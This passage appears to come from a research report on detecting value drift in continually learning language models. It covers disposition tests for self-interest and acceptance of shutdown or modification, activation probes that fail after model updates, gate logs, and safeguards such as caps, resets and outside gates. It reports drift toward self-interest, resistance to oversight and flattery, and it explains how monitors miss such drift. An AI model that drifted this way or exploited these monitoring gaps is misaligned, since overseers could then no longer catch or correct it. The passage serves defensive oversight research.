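Testers also need a way to tell a real change from noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built one for a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. It has 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings, and there are also 35 harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the answers as aligned or not:

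drift = percentage of aligned answers after the change − percentage in a reference model

Kaplan first checked that the instrument shows no drift when nothing has changed. Each model answered everything twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On self-interest, the 95 per cent interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models and settings, the number expected by chance.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful from 0 to 100 per cent. Kaplan compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers. This comparison matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself change behaviour, as the experiments on refusals showed.

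A single overall score would have missed the change. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions of behaviour, training Qwen on only harmful answers lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan repeated the measurement with a larger set of new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points, clearly more than noise.

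Reasoning before answering also hid drift. When 75 per cent of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 30.4 points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 points, too little to detect, with it on. Testers therefore need to test every setting users might choose. With a gated network, they could also compare the model's answers before and after clearing its fast weights, to isolate the effect of what it has learned in use.

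The smallest change in self-interest or acceptance of oversight that the instrument can reliably detect is about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the questions. Halving that threshold takes four times as many questions. If a model's score fell by 0.1 points a day and the threshold were 3 points, comparing the model with the previous day's version would almost never reveal the change, but comparing it with the released version would probably do so after about a month. Daily tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce about 18 false alarms a year for each dimension, so a positive result would need confirmation.

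*RADE* (2026) offers a simpler measure, the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, but the measure misses a changed answer if both versions still answer. It also needs a null test like Kaplan's, because a model that declines a borderline request half the time will give different outcomes in half of all pairs of repeated runs, even if the model hasn't changed.

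### Probes and invariances

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk updated in February 2026, Chan suggests checks that work while the model is in use, such as monitoring it with a classifier. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, needs less compute. Chan cautions that such methods had not yet been applied to continual learning and are probably not sufficient.

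*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) later tested whether probes still work after a model changes. Duan (not the Duan who studied plastic recurrent networks) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and then changed the models. A standard score measured how well the probes separated positive from negative examples, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. Fine-tuning lowered this score by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, while quantization, which stores the same weights less precisely, did so in only 1 to 3 per cent. Probes for private information suffered most and probes for refusal least. In a further experiment, aligning the new model's activity with the old model's repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without new labels.

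A probe can also become unusable while still ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's alarm threshold so that it flagged about 1 per cent of harmless prompts. After one ordinary model update, the same threshold flagged 15.12 per cent, although the ranking score barely changed in any of the main comparisons. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to 1 per cent. A model that learns continuously would need its threshold reset repeatedly, perhaps after a set amount of weight change rather than on fixed dates.

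Chan also suggests testing invariances, relationships that should hold even when the right answer changes. Traffic laws may differ between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them in the same way by day and by night. A similar test for values might check whether a model admits a mistake as readily to a pleased user as to an annoyed one. The tester doesn't need to know the current correct answer, but the test misses any change that affects both cases equally, so a car that ignores red lights both day and night would pass.

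Testers with access to the model's internals could look for the mechanisms behind its behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines taking the internal features that produce refusals, say 50 of them, and checking them after every batch of updates. An internal change can be a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of harm. In Kaplan's experiments, training Qwen on correct medical advice moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, but it didn't make the model's behaviour more self-interested.

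### What a log of the gate contains

Developers can record a learned gate's value at every step. The log would show when the model learned and how strongly the gate scaled each change, but not what the model learned.

Suppose the gate is 0.5 after each of two conversations. In the first, neurons A and C were active together, so the connection between them grew stronger, and in the second the same happened to B and D. The log contains 0.5 for both, though one conversation might have taught the model a user's name and the other a habit of flattery.

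If developers also recorded the activities, they would have the missing factors of the Hebbian rule and could reconstruct each weight change. The recording would take only two lists of numbers per layer, as in Schmidhuber's design. Developers would still have to work out what a link between two patterns of activity means for behaviour, and the records could contain private information about users.

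The gate log is more useful for choosing what to investigate. If the gate opened for 200 of 10,000 experiences, testers could start with those 200. For each one, they could load a copy of the model saved before the experience, replay the experience once with the gate open and once with it forced to zero, and compare the answers. Luo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for text prediction, keeping an update in one copy of a model and discarding it in another. They found that an update could improve prediction of the text it came from but worsen prediction of the next human-written passage. Most single updates would probably affect values too little for a questionnaire to detect, so testers would need to compare groups of updates.

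Testers could also examine the gate before release. They could present pairs of experiences, with a user approving of an honest answer in one and a flattering answer in the other, and record which opens the gate further. On a much smaller task, Levine and colleagues watched AutoHebb's gate close when the same pair of items was repeated. If flattery consistently opened the gate further, developers would have a warning before the model's values changed.

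### What each safeguard gives up

Developers can also limit what a learned gate is able to do.

| Safeguard | What it gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the gate after training | The ability to change what is worth learning | A bad gate stays bad, and its input can still change |
| Capping total change | Room for later learning | A small change can be harmful |
| Resetting fast weights | Whatever the model has learned since the last reset | Harm can occur before the reset |
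| Keeping a gate outside the model | Speed, computation and useful updates that fail its tests | Harm that its tests don't measure |

Fixing the gate seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by VisionHOPE's results so far. It also makes testing before release more informative, because testers can examine the same gate that users will get. But the gate's input and the model's values can still change as the rest of the network learns.

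*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits each weight to values that still round to the one in the released file. If the file stores a weight as 0.1 and the next possible values are 0 and 0.2, the weight can move between 0.05 and 0.15. The update is stored in a separate file, so developers can subtract it and recover the released model exactly. The paper does not claim that the released model's safety tests apply to the updated one. One failed update remained useless even after the team had moved every weight back inside its permitted range. Repeated updates also use up the room for change. In a sequence of six tasks, a model's score on each new task just after learning it fell from 0.761 to 0.376, even though the team re-rounded the weights every second task to make more room.

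The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. When Luo and colleagues let a model learn from its own continuing output, its weights moved by a relative distance of 0.00857 and it became much worse at predicting human-written text. When it learned from human-written text, its weights moved by 0.01759 and its predictions improved. A cap of 0.01 would have allowed the harmful run and restricted the useful one, which fits the argument of Peng and colleagues that limits on weights alone are not enough.

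Luo and colleagues also measured how much harm resets prevent and how much useful learning they remove. After about 128,000 tokens of learning from its own output, their smallest model's prediction error was 3.01 nats higher than that of a copy that discarded those updates, so it typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability that the copy did. Resetting the fast weights about every 8,000 tokens reduced the gap to 0.175 nats, or about 16 per cent less probability. But with the same resets, the model kept only 44.1 per cent of the benefit of learning from human-written text.

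An outside check by Luo and colleagues, called Settlement, did better. It tested each candidate set of weights on separate human-written text before keeping it. This left average gaps of 0.07 and −0.02 nats in two models and preserved learning from human-written text. The check needs trustworthy test material and extra computation. It measured only prediction, so a similar gate for values would need tests like Kaplan's and would have the same difficulty detecting small changes.

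Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, built an outside gate for a coding agent that stores written instructions while its weights stay frozen. A new instruction has to improve results on private tests, keep expected relationships between program outputs intact, and avoid damaging performance on earlier kinds of task. Over 27 runs, the gate accepted 63 instructions, and the team observed no harmful ones among them. More permissive gates could achieve higher average scores, but they let some immediate losses through. Cheng and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition for updates to help on average:

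share of good proposals × chance of accepting them × average gain > share of harmful proposals × chance of accepting them × average loss

A harmful update to a model's values might cause a very large loss on average, so even a low chance of accepting one could be too high. Adding tests helps most when they fail in different ways. If two tests each miss 10 per cent of harmful updates, together they miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent when they miss the same updates.

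Repeated attempts also weaken an outside gate. *SoftModel* (2026), which describes another gate of this kind, warns that if many candidates are tested on the same small set of questions, one will eventually pass by luck. If each harmful candidate has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63 per cent. Developers can lower this risk by using fresh questions and requiring a clear margin of improvement. They would also need to compare each candidate with both the released model and the latest version, to catch changes that pass individually but add up.
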